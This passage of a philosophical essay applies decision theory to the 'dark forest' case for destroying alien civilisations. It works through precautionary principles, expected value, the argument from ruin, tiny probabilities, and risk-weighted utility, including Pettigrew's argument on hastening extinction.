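Steel thinks the contradiction arises because people leave out *proportionality*, the idea that a precaution should be as aggressive as the plausibility and severity of the threat warrant. Steel divides this into two requirements. *Consistency* means that the version of the principle we use to justify a precaution must not also recommend against it. *Efficiency* means that, among the precautions that pass this test, we should prefer the cheaper ones. Steel suggests that the principle might be unable to justify pre-emptive war, such as the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, because it cannot do so if every version that recommends the war also recommends against it.

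Under the version of the precautionary principle that says "if something might possibly lead to our extinction, prevent it", a strike on an armed stranger fails the same test, because the strike might possibly lead to our extinction too. If the version instead requires some scientific evidence of danger, the strike passes when we have evidence that the stranger is hostile and none that it could retaliate. That would be unusual, because evidence that the stranger can attack is normally also evidence about its ability to retaliate.

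As with risk minimisation, the result also depends on what counts as the catastrophe. If the destruction of any civilisation counts, a strike on a civilisation fails the consistency test. If only our own extinction counts, sterilising a planet of microbes may pass, since microbes cannot retaliate. Efficiency then favours any cheaper option that also passes, such as sending a probe to watch the planet. A defender of elimination can object that watching leaves slightly more risk than sterilising. Proportionality is meant to answer that objection, because sterilising a planet is too aggressive a response to so remote a threat. But a strict risk minimiser has no reason to accept proportionality. Steel's account shows how to be cautious without contradiction, but it does not prove that giving survival absolute priority is illogical.

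### Trying to be moderately cautious

Most defenders of precaution want a rule somewhere between absolute priority for survival and an ordinary weighing of gains and losses. They would sacrifice a lot to avoid catastrophe, but not everything, and they would ignore trivial risks. Several theorems show that such a rule is hard to state without giving up something else that seems reasonable.

The philosopher Martin Peterson started this line of work in 2006 with the rule that we should prefer whichever of two acts is less likely to be fatal, and be indifferent if they are equally likely to be fatal. *Deep uncertainty and incommensurability* proves that this rule conflicts with a modest principle about chances. The principle is that if an act is more likely to bring a worse outcome than a better one, we should prefer an otherwise identical act that swaps those two chances.

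Imagine two ways of leaving a stranger alone, each with a 10 per cent chance of our extinction. The first has a 60 per cent chance of leading to friendly trade and a 30 per cent chance of leading to nothing. The second has a 30 per cent chance of trade and a 60 per cent chance of nothing. Under Peterson's rule, both are acceptable because they are equally likely to be fatal. Under the principle about chances, only the first is acceptable, assuming we prefer trade to nothing. The published proof uses two fatal outcomes, one worse than the other, but the conflict arises in the same way.

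The proof does not require numerical probabilities. It allows for events whose likelihoods we cannot compare, and for options we cannot rank because they involve incomparable values. It assumes only that whenever we face a set of options, at least one is acceptable. A defender of Peterson's rule therefore can't avoid its conclusion merely by appealing to deep uncertainty or incomparable values.

An easier way out is to drop the demand for indifference when the risks are equal. *Deep uncertainty and incommensurability* acknowledges that advocates of precaution may want to do this. The two-score rule for minimising risk already does, since it uses ordinary value to break ties. This theorem therefore does not affect the elimination policy.

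Peterson also proposed a milder rule, which requires us to avoid the riskier act only if the possible catastrophes are equally bad, neither is negligibly unlikely, and the difference in likelihood is large enough. The same paper proves that this rule is inconsistent with accepting even one trade-off of the kind it forbids. Suppose a rise in the risk of extinction from 1 to 3 per cent counts as large enough, but we would accept it in return for ending all disease. The rule then forbids an option that we judge acceptable.

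The theorem may seem, put like this, to do little more than restate the disagreement. It is useful because it doesn't need a stronger assumption that critics had attacked in Peterson's original proof, that some gain could exactly offset a rise in the risk of catastrophe. Steel had objected that exact offsetting makes no sense when we can rank outcomes only roughly. A defender of the rule now has to say that no gain could ever make such a rise acceptable, and some will be willing to do that.

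### When small differences add up

Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, examines what happens when small differences in risk don't count under a cautious rule. Suppose we know of two strangers, and undetected parties already give us a 1 per cent chance of extinction. Each known stranger we spare adds 0.6 percentage points. Under our rule, we always choose the safer policy if the difference in risk is at least one percentage point, and otherwise may decide by what the strikes cost.

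| Policy | Chance of extinction | Loss from strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Strike both | 1.0% | 60 |
| Spare one | 1.6% | 30 |
| Spare both | 2.2% | 0 |

We prefer sparing one to striking both, because the difference in risk is only 0.6 points and we avoid a loss of 30. For the same reason, we prefer sparing both to sparing one. But the difference in risk between sparing both and striking both is 1.2 points, which is too large to ignore, so we prefer striking both to sparing both. Whichever policy we choose, we prefer another. These preferences violate *transitivity*, the requirement that if we prefer A to B and B to C, we do not prefer C to A. Decision theorists often object that someone with such preferences would pay a little for each exchange and end up with the policy they started with and less money.

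Stefánsson's theorem needs two further conditions. The first is that some increase in the risk of catastrophe, above a negligible amount, can be acceptable in return for a better chance of ordinary goods. The second is that it is possible to raise the risk enough to trigger the cautious rule. The second is hard to deny, because a rule that nothing could trigger would have no effect.

Defenders of precaution could reject the first condition and refuse all such trade-offs. That keeps their preferences transitive, but it brings them back to something close to risk minimisation. Stefánsson finds that position too implausible to discuss seriously, and notes that many defenders of the principle disown it. Defenders of precaution could instead give up transitivity, as a few philosophers have suggested for other reasons.

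A third option is to use the rule only when we can't even say which act is more likely to end in catastrophe. The theorem does not cover such complete ignorance, although Stefánsson thinks we are almost never in it. The rule would then not apply in the dark forest argument, because anyone who accepts its premise 3, that a strike makes our destruction less likely, has already compared the acts.

Another approach, described in *Deep uncertainty and incommensurability*, applies caution and trade-offs one after the other. It starts with the whole range of probabilities that we cannot exclude, and keeps only the options that have the highest expected value under at least one of them. From these, it picks the option whose lowest expected value across the range is highest.

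Suppose *p*, the chance that the stranger is hostile, is between 0.1 and 0.5, and that a strike always works. The range includes values on both sides of 0.3, so the first step removes neither option. At worst, leaving the stranger alone has an expected loss of 50, against 30 for the strike, so the rule favours the strike. If *p* cannot be higher than 0.2, the first step removes the strike, but a rule that put avoiding catastrophe first would still require it.

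In this simple case, the two-step rule recommends a strike exactly when we can't rule out a value of *p* above 0.3. A cautious decider can therefore spare the one-in-a-billion stranger if they are willing to rule out values above 0.3. Someone who refuses to rule out any value of *p* will strike, unless they also refuse to rule out that their own weapon is certain to fail and provoke a fatal reprisal. The worst-case expected loss is then 100 for both acts.

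### A thousand strikes

A rule can also ignore every risk below a fixed level, the *de minimis* threshold. This is not the same as ignoring small differences, and it is compatible with transitivity. But Stefánsson proves that it conflicts with another plausible requirement, which is that we should prefer one option to another overall if we prefer it in each separate respect and the respects don't affect each other. For example, someone who would rather live in Boston than in Miami in every season should prefer Boston overall.

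A regulator that ignores risks below a threshold can violate this requirement. Each of a hundred farm chemicals may carry a risk below the threshold, so the regulator approves each one. But the hundred together may carry a risk above it, so under the same rule the regulator must reject the set. This can happen even if the chemicals do not interact.

Suppose we ignore any chance of extinction below 1 in 1,000, and each strike has a 1 in 2,000 chance of provoking a fatal reprisal. We would then ignore that chance every time. If the strikes are independent, however, three are enough to take the total chance above the threshold. Over 1,000 strikes, the chance of at least one fatal reprisal is 1 − (1,999/2,000)^1,000, or about 39 per cent. Keeping that total below 1 in 1,000 would require a weapon with a chance of no more than about one in a million per strike.

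Stefánsson's proof again assumes that we accept some trade-offs between catastrophe and ordinary goods, that risks can rise far enough to cross the threshold, and that the threshold does not vary too much. A defender of precaution could let the threshold vary with the number of decisions, but Stefánsson doubts that a threshold adjusted whenever it causes trouble could offer practical guidance. A defender could also deny that it is irrational to judge the parts differently from the whole. Stefánsson accepts that this reply is available, but points out that in practice a planner would have to judge every policy they will ever consider at the same time, which nobody can do. This is a particular problem for a civilisation with an elimination policy, since it cannot know how many strangers it will find.

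The same arithmetic applies to sparing strangers. If we spare 1,000 of them, and each has an independent 1 in 2,000 chance of being hostile, there is again a 39 per cent chance that at least one will destroy us. A defender of the elimination policy can fairly say that ignoring small threats is no safer than ignoring small reprisals. We therefore need to compare the total risk from sparing strangers with the total risk from reprisals.

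The total risk depends on whether the individual risks are connected. Suppose that each stranger has a 1 in 500 chance of being hostile, while the chance of a fatal reprisal per strike remains 1 in 2,000. With a threshold of 1 in 1,000, we take hostility seriously and ignore reprisals, so we strike each stranger as we find it. If the strangers' intentions are independent, this is the safer policy. Sparing all 1,000 strangers would give us about an 86 per cent chance of destruction, compared with 39 per cent if we strike them all.

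But perhaps the strangers' intentions all depend on a single unknown fact, such as whether civilisations that survive for long enough all become aggressive. If there is a 1 in 500 chance that they do, and otherwise none is hostile, then sparing them all carries a 1 in 500 chance of destruction. Reprisals may still be independent, because each depends on whether a particular weapon leaves survivors. Striking everybody then raises our chance of destruction from 0.2 per cent to about 39 per cent, although each strike looked cautious when considered alone. This is the danger in Hansson's remaining conclusion, that local caution may add up to global incaution. To find out whether we are in that position, we have to estimate how the strangers' intentions are related, which we cannot do from the bare possibility that any one of them is hostile.

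## Expected value: counting what the strike costs

Someone who maximises expected value also wants to avoid extinction, but weighs each reduction in the risk against the loss needed to achieve it. In the running example, where a sure strike is a loss of 30 and extinction is a loss of 100, striking has the higher expected value only if *p* is above 0.3.

### The break-even point

The figure of 30 combines several costs, and it helps to separate them. Let *w* be the weight that the decider gives to the stranger's existence relative to its own, so that *w* = 0 means it counts for nothing and *w* = 1 means it counts equally. Destroying the stranger is then a loss of 100 × *w*. If *k* stands for all the other costs, a sure strike pays only if

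100 × *p* > 100 × *w* + *k*.

When the strike has no other downsides, this condition becomes *p* > *w*. A civilisation that values a stranger's existence at a tenth of its own should strike only if the stranger is more than 10 per cent likely to be hostile.

If we value the two civilisations equally, striking never has a higher expected value than peace, because the probability that the stranger would destroy us cannot exceed 1. Even if it were 1, one civilisation would die whether or not we struck, so the two choices would be equally bad. Any further loss from striking would make peace the better choice.

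One might give less weight to a hostile civilisation's existence, but "hostile" in this example includes a people whose distant descendants will attack us out of fear, and it is hard to see why everyone now alive there should count for nothing. If a hostile civilisation's existence did count for nothing, destroying the stranger would be a loss only if the stranger were peaceful, and a strike with no other downsides would have positive expected value when *p* is above *w*/(1 + *w*). At equal weight, this threshold is 0.5, so we could strike a stranger that was more likely than not to be hostile.

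The other losses raise the break-even point further. A peaceful neighbour might have traded with us or taught us a science that developed independently of ours. If that would have been worth 5, then at *p* = 0.1 the strike's expected loss rises by 0.9 × 5, or 4.5. The weapon may take relatively few of an advanced society's resources. The projectile in the forum post carries about as much energy as humanity now uses in eight days.

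Exposure could add much more to the expected loss. *MAD with Aliens?* (2013) models interstellar attack and retaliation to show the difficulties an attacker faces, and Dam notes that an unobserved party might respond to one course of action with help and to another with an attack. If firing the weapon makes it 2 percentage points more likely that somebody else destroys us, the expected loss rises by 2. Even a decider with a free weapon and no concern for strangers should then spare any stranger less than 2 per cent likely to be hostile.

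### How many harmless parties die

If each stranger is hostile with probability *p*, an elimination policy destroys on average (1 − *p*)/*p* harmless parties for every hostile one. The last column of the table gives the break-even weight for a strike that is certain to succeed and has no other downsides.

| Probability of hostility | Harmless parties destroyed per hostile one | Strike pays only if *w* is below |
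|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 0.3 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 0.1 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 0.01 |
| One in a billion | 999,999,999 | One in a billion |

At *p* = 1 per cent, the policy destroys 99 harmless civilisations for each hostile one. We could accept that only if we valued the hundred civilisations together at less than our own.

This comparison is still too generous to the policy, because we can be destroyed only once. Suppose there are 100 strangers, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of being hostile, and we give each of them a weight of 0.008. Each strike seems worthwhile on its own, since it causes a loss of 0.8 and removes an expected loss of 1. But striking all 100 causes a loss of 80, while sparing them all leaves a chance of 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent, that at least one is hostile, which is an expected loss of only about 63.

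The two calculations differ because removing one threat does little good while 99 others remain. The first strike lowers our chance of destruction by about 0.37 percentage points, which is not worth a loss of 0.8. The next strike gains more than it loses only when few strangers are left, and by then we have lost more than we could get back. This comparison assumes that an early extinction is no worse than a late one. Holding back also means accepting a 63 per cent chance of being destroyed, which many people would find very hard.

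### The one percent doctrine

A remark by Dick Cheney, then the American vice president, has become a well-known example of acting on a small probability as though it were large. In PBS NewsHour's *The One Percent Doctrine*, the journalist Ron Suskind reads from a 2006 book of the same name, which describes a briefing Cheney received in November 2001. The CIA had learned that Osama bin Laden had met Pakistani nuclear scientists a few weeks before the attacks of 11 September. By Suskind's account, Cheney replied that if there was even a 1 per cent chance that such scientists were helping al-Qaeda build a bomb, the government had to "treat it as a certainty" when deciding how to respond.

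Expected value is a sensible idea close to Cheney's. He was talking about what Time quotes as a "low-probability, high-impact event", and expected value also gives an unlikely event more weight when its consequences are worse. If a nuclear attack is a loss of 100 and an investigation is a loss of 0.5, a 1 per cent chance of an attack is enough to justify the investigation.

Treating the chance as a certainty can reverse the decision. At *p* = 0.01, leaving our stranger alone has an expected loss of 1, while a strike has a loss of 30. If we treat the 1 per cent as 100 per cent, the expected loss from leaving the stranger alone rises to 100 while the loss from a strike stays at 30, so striking looks better. If a strike had no other losses, we would then strike any stranger whose existence we valued at less than our own, even though the actual probability justifies a strike only if *w* is below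 0.01.

The doctrine also gives too much weight to very small differences in evidence. If it applies only from 1 per cent upwards, a stranger at 0.99 per cent has an expected loss of 0.99, while one at 1 per cent has an expected loss of 100. Stefánsson describes the same problem with *de minimis* thresholds, using the example of the Large Hadron Collider. If one more professor's dissent raised the estimated risk of a black hole just above the threshold, a risk minimiser would have to abandon the experiment, however valuable it was.

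Above the threshold, better evidence makes no difference. *Summer Reading* (2006), a blog essay on Suskind's book, points out that almost any hunch has a 1 per cent chance of being right, and that once a hunch meets the standard, further research seems pointless. In The American Prospect's *Doctrinal Errors*, Suskind calls the resulting threshold "mere suspicion". Such a low threshold also makes it hard to set priorities. In *Precautionary Principle vs. Expected Values*, Tomasik imagines two new pesticides, one that looks very likely to cause cancer and one that shows no sign of it. A regulator who assumes the worst about anything uncertain must spend equally on controlling both. Likewise, a civilisation that treats every suspicion as certain has no reason to deal with a probable enemy before an improbable one.

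We also cannot apply the doctrine evenly. If a stranger is 1 per cent likely to be hostile, it is 99 per cent likely to be peaceful. Both chances are at least 1 per cent, so we would have to treat the stranger as certainly hostile and certainly peaceful. The doctrine recommends a strike only because we choose to exaggerate the chance of hostility and not the chance of peace. *Summer Reading* makes a similar complaint about policy, since even a sceptic should grant a 1 per cent chance that carbon emissions will be devastating, and the doctrine would treat that as a certainty too.

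### When a strike is worth its cost

Expected value still recommends a strike when *w* and *k* are small and *p* is not. Suppose that one of the "deadly probes" in Brin's review has already sterilised two planets and is now approaching ours. Like an asteroid, it has nobody aboard and cannot feel anything, so *w* is zero. If *p* is 0.6 and the loss from firing is 2, holding back is worse because it loses us 60 on average.

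Concern for others can also be a reason to strike. If a hostile stranger would destroy four other civilisations as well as ours, the expected loss is 500 × *p* from leaving it alone and 100 from a strike at equal weight. The strike then has the lower expected loss if *p* is above 0.2. So the result that a strike at equal weight never has the lower expected loss holds only when the stranger threatens only us.

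We had evidence against the probe, but the same calculation can recommend destroying a living civilisation about which we know almost nothing. Someone who gives strangers no weight, expects no reprisal and can fire at a cost of 0.1 should strike whenever *p* is above 0.1 per cent. If the strike costs nothing, maximising expected value and minimising risk lead to the same choices, because extinction is the only loss to count.

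A defender of the dark forest argument could therefore accept expected value and argue for a very low *w*. Some partiality towards one's own civilisation seems reasonable, just as parents may care more for their own children, but only extreme partiality would support the elimination policy. Someone who would sacrifice two foreign civilisations to save their own has a *w* of about 0.5, which does not justify a strike at *p* = 0.1, let alone at one in a billion. The decider may also be unsure what *w* should be. If there is time to learn more about the stranger, waiting may be better than either act.

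### The argument from ruin

The most serious reply is that we should not average an irrecoverable loss with ordinary gains and losses. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, call such a loss ruin. A gambler who loses an entire fortune has nothing left to bet, and so cannot try to win it back as he could after losing half.

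Averages can mislead a gambler. Suppose someone stakes everything, every round, on a 60 per cent chance of doubling it. The expected fortune grows by a fifth each round and reaches 38 times the starting sum after twenty rounds, but the chance of having anything left by then is about 1 in 27,000. The average is high only because the few gamblers who win every round would be extremely rich.

Small risks of ruin also accumulate, as the chances of reprisal did over a thousand strikes. If we keep taking the same risk for long enough, ruin is almost certain. Taleb and colleagues conclude that we should treat any genuine risk of total ruin "as if it were inevitable", which sounds much like Cheney's remark. They think ordinary cost-benefit analysis does not apply in such cases.

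This is partly right, because a series of risks can be too dangerous even when each one looks small. But we can allow for that by calculating the expected value of the whole series, as we did with the 100 strangers. Ruin becomes inevitable only if the risk does not fall quickly enough. If the chance starts at 1 in 10,000 and halves each time, the total never exceeds 1 in 5,000, however long we continue. The gambler's mistake is to value money in proportion to its amount and ignore what it is like to have none. In the running example, the loss of 100 is meant to include everything we would miss if we no longer existed.

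Even if we accept the argument from ruin, it is a poor argument for striking. Each strike on an armed stranger risks a fatal reprisal, so an elimination policy is itself a long series of small risks of ruin. Taleb and colleagues place the burden of proof on whoever proposes a dangerous action. They also warn against adding a new intervention to remove a danger, because they think its indirect effects are likely to create the risks it was meant to prevent. When a harm cannot spread, they compare overreacting to it with having dangerous surgery to remove a benign growth.

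Taleb and colleagues apply the same reasoning to genetically modified crops, which they oppose. They compare defending these crops as a way to prevent famine to urging people to play Russian roulette to escape poverty, because both accept a new risk of ruin to solve a problem that has safer solutions. They prefer to stop whatever is creating a danger, or to put up barriers that keep a disaster from spreading. For a civilisation afraid of its neighbours, a strike is the sort of intervention Taleb and colleagues warn against, while settling several distant worlds would be a barrier of the kind they prefer.

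The target also faces ruin, which is certain if the strike succeeds. Taleb and colleagues count the irreversible end of life on a planet as ruin for nature, and the dark forest argument is a case for inflicting it. Someone could still hold that only our own ruin matters, but that is a claim about *w* that the mathematics of ruin does not support.

### Infinite losses

Taleb and colleagues give another reason for leaving ruin out of the average. They measure a harm by adding up the destruction over the time it lasts. Extinction is permanent, so they treat its harm as infinite. Even a tiny chance of an infinite loss is an infinite expected loss, which no finite gain can offset.

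But differences in probability then stop mattering too, as in the case of Smith's doctor and the three drugs. Some chance of extinction remains whatever we do, so striking has the same infinite expected loss as surrendering all our weapons to the stranger.

Treating survival as an infinite gain does not help us decide whether to strike. *Taking Stock of Infinite Value* discusses an objection that several philosophers have made to Pascal's wager. If you flip a coin to decide whether to believe in God, you still have some chance of an infinite reward, so your expected reward is also infinite. Likewise, if survival is infinitely good, striking has infinite expected value, and so does striking only if a coin lands heads. Leaving the stranger alone does too, because we might well survive.

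The two-score rule, which comes from *Modeling the precautionary principle with lexical utilities*, breaks these ties, but only by returning us to risk minimisation.

It is doubtful that extinction is an infinite loss. We lose the future we would otherwise have had, and if ruin is bound to come eventually, that future may well be finite. A civilisation with a constant 1 in 10,000 chance of ruin each year can expect to last 10,000 years on average. The claim that ruin is inevitable therefore weakens the claim that the loss is infinite, unless we can reduce the yearly risk fast enough to have some chance of lasting for ever. Stefánsson also assumes that the badness of human extinction is finite, and quotes the philosopher John Broome's reason: "We are a finite species living on a finite planet." A civilisation that spreads through space is less obviously finite. But if its extinction is an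 infinite loss, the stranger's may be too, and a successful strike makes that loss certain.

### Tiny chances of enormous losses

We can make a similar argument by supposing that our extinction would be an enormous but finite loss. If our descendants might fill a galaxy, perhaps the loss is 100 trillion instead of 100. If the loss from a strike is still only 30, striking has the higher expected value whenever *p* is above about one in three trillion, so almost every stranger would be worth destroying.

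This is part of a wider dispute about tiny probabilities. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine that you are dying and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth ten years that works with probability 0.999, then for one worth a hundred years that is slightly less likely to work, and so on. Each swap looks good. After 50,000 swaps, you hold a ticket for an unimaginably long life that has less than one chance in 10^21 of working, and you die that night.

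Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of how to value such prospects has at least one of three unattractive features: it is reckless, it is timid, or it violates transitivity. A *reckless* theory lets you give up any sure benefit for an arbitrarily small chance of a sufficiently large one. A *timid* theory sometimes lets you refuse an arbitrarily large increase in a benefit to avoid a tiny fall in its probability. The same problem arises with losses, where a reckless decider accepts a large and certain loss to avoid a minute chance of a sufficiently greater one. Someone who strikes the one-in-three-trillion stranger because our future is so valuable is reasoning this way.

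If we maximise expected value, we can avoid recklessness about losses only by putting a limit on how bad things can get. Beckstead and Thomas are especially sceptical of such a limit, because extra years of suffering do not seem to become less bad as they add up. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) argues that refusing to let tiny chances of vast value decide our choices also has severe problems. One is that our choices could depend on remote events we cannot affect, such as what happened in ancient Egypt. This can happen if total value has a ceiling, because the worth of a further gain then depends on how close past events have brought us to it.

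Tarsney (2026), in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, defends a position between the extremes. On this view, we can rationally take a range of attitudes to extreme risks, but in real circumstances we must very often rank our options by expected value, even when that gives great weight to small probabilities. We keep some freedom to depart from that ranking in sufficiently extreme cases. The one-in-three-trillion stranger may be such a case, and if so, a decider could reasonably spare it even if a full calculation favoured the strike.

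But the size of our future does not by itself favour a strike, because the stranger may have an enormous future too. The figure of one in three trillion came from raising our stake to 100 trillion while leaving the loss from striking at 30. If the stranger's descendants might also fill a galaxy, and we give their future a weight *w* of 0.1, destroying it is a loss of 10 trillion. The strike is then worthwhile only if *p* is above 0.1, the same threshold as when our own stake was 100. Larger stakes on both sides make the cost of the weapon negligible, but they do not change *w*.

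Someone who gives the stranger no weight still has to consider other remote possibilities. In *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, Hiller and Hasan (2023) discuss an unarmed mugger who promises Pascal a fantastic reward for handing over his wallet. They argue that Pascal may discount this tiny chance if there are many similar unmentioned rewards that he might get by refusing. A stranger that might one day destroy our descendants might also save them from something else. With no evidence either way, these chances may offset each other. Once we have some evidence of hostility, they no longer do, and the decision depends on how strong that evidence is.

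## Risk aversion and the case for ending one's own species

Someone can reject risk minimisation and still think that maximising expected value gives too little weight to disaster. A *risk-averse* decider considers every outcome but gives the worse ones more weight than their probabilities alone would. The philosopher Lara Buchak, in *Weighing the risks of climate change*, recommends this as an alternative to the precautionary principle because it often supports similar policies but still counts the downsides of precautions. Risk aversion can support the dark forest argument by justifying a strike where expected value does not, though less often than one might expect. It has also been used to argue for hastening our own extinction.

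### Risk-weighted expected utility

In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew (2022) imagines a birdwatcher, Sheila, who enjoys each new species exactly as much as the last. At one nature reserve she is sure to see 49 new species. At another she has a 50 per cent chance of seeing 100 and otherwise sees none. The second reserve has the higher expected value, 50 against 49, yet it seems reasonable to prefer the first.

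Buchak's theory, *risk-weighted expected utility*, permits this preference. Rank an act's possible outcomes by value from the worst, *u*₁, to the best, *u*ₙ, and let *P*ᵢ be the probability of an outcome at least as good as *u*ᵢ. The act is then worth

*u*₁ + *r*(*P*₂) × (*u*₂ − *u*₁) + … + *r*(*P*ₙ) × (*u*ₙ − *u*ₙ₋₁).

We start with the worst outcome, since we are sure to do at least that well. We then add each successive improvement, weighted by a function *r* of our chance of doing at least that well. The function represents our attitude to risk and rises from *r*(0) = 0 to *r*(1) = 1. If *r*(*x*) = *x*, the formula gives the ordinary expected value. If *r*(*x*) = *x*^*k* and *k* is greater than 1, the chances of doing better than the worst count for less, so we are risk-averse. At *k* = 1.5, Sheila's gamble is worth 100 × 0.5^1.5, or about 35 species for certain.

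In the running example, a sure strike is worth −30 whatever *k* is. Leaving the stranger alone gives at worst −100, with a 1 − *p* chance of doing 100 better, so it is worth −100 + 100 × (1 − *p*)^*k*. The strike is therefore better if *p* is above 1 − 0.7^(1/*k*).

| *k* | Strike if *p* is above |
|---|---|
| 1 (expected value) | 30% |
| 1.5 | 21% |
| 2 | 16% |
| 5 | 6.9% |
| 10 | 3.5% |
| 100 | 0.36% |

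As *k* grows, the break-even point falls towards zero, so for any stranger who might be hostile, some degree of risk aversion would justify a strike. But for the one-in-a-billion stranger, *k* would have to be more than 350 million. Anyone that cautious would rather see one bird for certain than take a 999,999-in-a-million chance of seeing 100.

Buchak thinks there is a limit to how risk-averse we can reasonably be. According to Mogensen (2024), *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, Buchak puts it close to the point where we care five times as much about the worse half of an act's outcomes as about the better half. With this form of *r*, that limit corresponds to a *k* of about 2.6 and a break-even point of about 13 per cent. Risk aversion within this limit can more than halve the probability needed for a strike, but an elimination policy needs a reason to act on far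 smaller probabilities. When *p* is tiny, the formula roughly multiplies it by *k*, so at *k* = 2 we treat a one-in-a-billion threat roughly as we would otherwise treat a two-in-a-billion threat.

A risk-averse decider must also consider that the weapon might fail. If a strike fails 5 per cent of the time and survivors destroy us, the break-even point is 20.5 per cent at *k* = 2, and it never falls below 5 per cent however large *k* becomes. When *k* is very large, we are comparing only two chances of extinction, as a risk minimiser would. If we value the stranger's civilisation as highly as our own, no amount of risk aversion favours striking a stranger who threatens only us, because striking causes a certain loss of 100, which is no better than the worst that could happen if we held back.

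### The independence axiom

Many decision theorists reject risk-weighted expected utility because it violates *independence*. Under this axiom, if two options have the same result in some event, that result should not affect which option we prefer. The best-known challenge to independence comes from the economist Maurice Allais, who in 1953 described choices like these, in which we draw one of 100 numbered tickets.

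| Gamble | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $5 million | $0 |
| B | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| C | $0 | $5 million | $0 |
| D | $0 | $1 million | $1 million |

People tend to prefer B to A, because B makes them rich for certain. They also tend to prefer C to D, because both are long shots and C pays more. But A and B differ only on the last 11 tickets, and on those tickets A pays the same as C, and B pays the same as D. Independence therefore requires anyone who prefers B to A to prefer D to C. Maximising expected value satisfies independence, so it cannot produce these common preferences, however we value the sums of money. Buchak's theory can produce them, and its supporters regard this as a merit.

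The drawback is that we can make a plan and later prefer to abandon it. Suppose *k* = 2 and we have picked up a signal that is as likely to come from a dead star as from a civilisation. If there is a civilisation, the chance that it is hostile is 20 per cent. We will soon use a telescope to find out which it is, but before then we have to plan what to do if we find a civilisation. A plan to strike has a 50 per cent chance of a loss of 30, so it is worth −30 + 30 × 0.5², or −22.5. A plan to hold back has a 10 per cent chance of extinction, a loss of 100, so it is worth −100 + 100 × 0.9², or −19. We therefore plan to hold back.

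The telescope then finds a civilisation. A strike is now worth −30 and holding back is worth −100 + 100 × 0.8², or −36, so we strike, even though we have learned nothing about its intentions and our plan had already allowed for this discovery. Someone maximising expected value would have held back both times.

Pettigrew (2022), in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, answers a related objection. Suppose Sheila chooses between a safe reserve and a risky one on Monday, and again on Tuesday, and the two risky reserves do well in opposite circumstances. If she chooses the safe reserve both times, she sees 98 species, but choosing the risky one both times would have guaranteed her 100. Pettigrew replies that if Sheila knows about both choices in advance, she will consider them together and choose the guaranteed 100. If she doesn't know, her worse result doesn't prove that she is irrational,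 because people who maximise expected value can also end up with a losing pair of bets when their evidence changes between the two.

This is a fair answer for Sheila, but foresight helps less in the case of the signal. There, we can foresee that we will abandon the plan to spare a civilisation once we find one. Unless we can bind ourselves in advance, we cannot carry out the plan we think best.

### Why a risk-averse chooser might prefer extinction

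The danger so far has come from a stranger, but Pettigrew's argument is about dangers that our own future may contain. Pettigrew is arguing against *longtermism*, the view that our most urgent priorities are to secure a long future and make the lives in it better. The usual case for longtermism is that pursuing these priorities has the highest expected value. Pettigrew imagines a donor who can do nothing, give to a Happy Future Fund that works to prevent extinction and improve future lives, or give to a Quiet End Foundation that works towards a peaceful, painless end to humanity. The example has four possible futures.

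| Future | Value | Probability if the donor does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10^19 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Long and mediocre, or shorter and happy | 10^11 | about 99% |
| Extinction within a century | 10^4 | 1 in 100 |
| Long and miserable | −10^19 | 1 in 10 million |

One unit is a year of extremely happy human life, so a future in which 10 billion people live such lives for a billion years is worth 10^19 units. The miserable future is worth −10^19 units. Either gift changes the probability of extinction by 1 in 100,000, and the probabilities of the other futures change in proportion.

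1. The right act is the one that the correct theory of choice recommends when we measure outcomes by their moral value, taken here to be total happiness minus suffering.
2. The correct theory is risk-weighted expected utility.
3. Preventing extinction makes a long miserable future more likely, as well as a long happy one.
4. With the numbers above, even a moderately risk-averse donor should prefer the Quiet End Foundation.
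5. When our choices may harm others, we should adopt a combination of their attitudes to risk that gives extra weight to the more cautious, and most people are risk-averse.
6. So everyone should prefer the Quiet End Foundation, including donors who do not mind risk.

The third premise is plausible because an attempt to secure a long and happy future may make the future long without making it happy. Pettigrew adds that protective research can create new dangers. For example, if virologists make a virus more harmful to prepare for natural mutations, it may escape, or someone may use it to hold whole societies to ransom.

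The fourth premise follows from arithmetic. By expected value, a gift to the Happy Future Fund is worth about a billion years of extremely happy life. At *k* = 1.5, the formula raises the probability of the best outcome, the happy future, to the power of 1.5, which reduces its weight from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 32 million. The weight of the miserable future rises from 1 in 10 million to 1.5 in 10 million. The miserable future then has nearly five times the weight of the happy one, although it is a hundred times less likely, so a gift that makes both less likely is an improvement.

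Most of this effect comes from discounting a small chance of something wonderful, rather than from magnifying a small chance of something terrible. The result therefore does not carry over to the one-in-a-billion stranger. Peace is almost certain if we leave that stranger alone, so the formula hardly discounts it.

Pettigrew finds that when *k* is 1.5 or more, the fourth premise holds whatever the initial probability of extinction. It also holds under some changes in what we value. If art, science and other achievements made the happy future 2.5 times as good, the Quiet End Foundation would still be the better choice at *k* = 1.5, and at *k* = 1.6 it would be the better choice even if they made that future 8 times as good. The result is less secure if both charities also improve the chances of a good future for those who survive. As that improvement grows, the Happy Future Fund soon becomes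 the better choice at *k* = 1.5, though a more risk-averse donor may still prefer extinction.

Much also depends on the probability of the miserable future, which is very hard to estimate. If we lower it from 1 in 10 million to 1 in a billion and leave the other numbers alone, even a donor with a *k* of 2 should prefer the Happy Future Fund, because the benefit of the middling future then outweighs the added risk of misery.

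Pettigrew supports the fifth premise with the example of eight hikers roped together below a summit. If the leader climbs on and falls, all of them will be badly hurt. Five would take the risk and three would not, but there is no time to ask, and Pettigrew thinks the leader should turn back. Under Buchak's stricter principle, when we choose for someone else, we should assume they have the most cautious reasonable attitude to risk unless we know otherwise. Pettigrew objects that a one-in-a-million chance that someone would refuse a risk would then stop us from taking it for them, and so prefers to give the cautious extra weight but not a veto.

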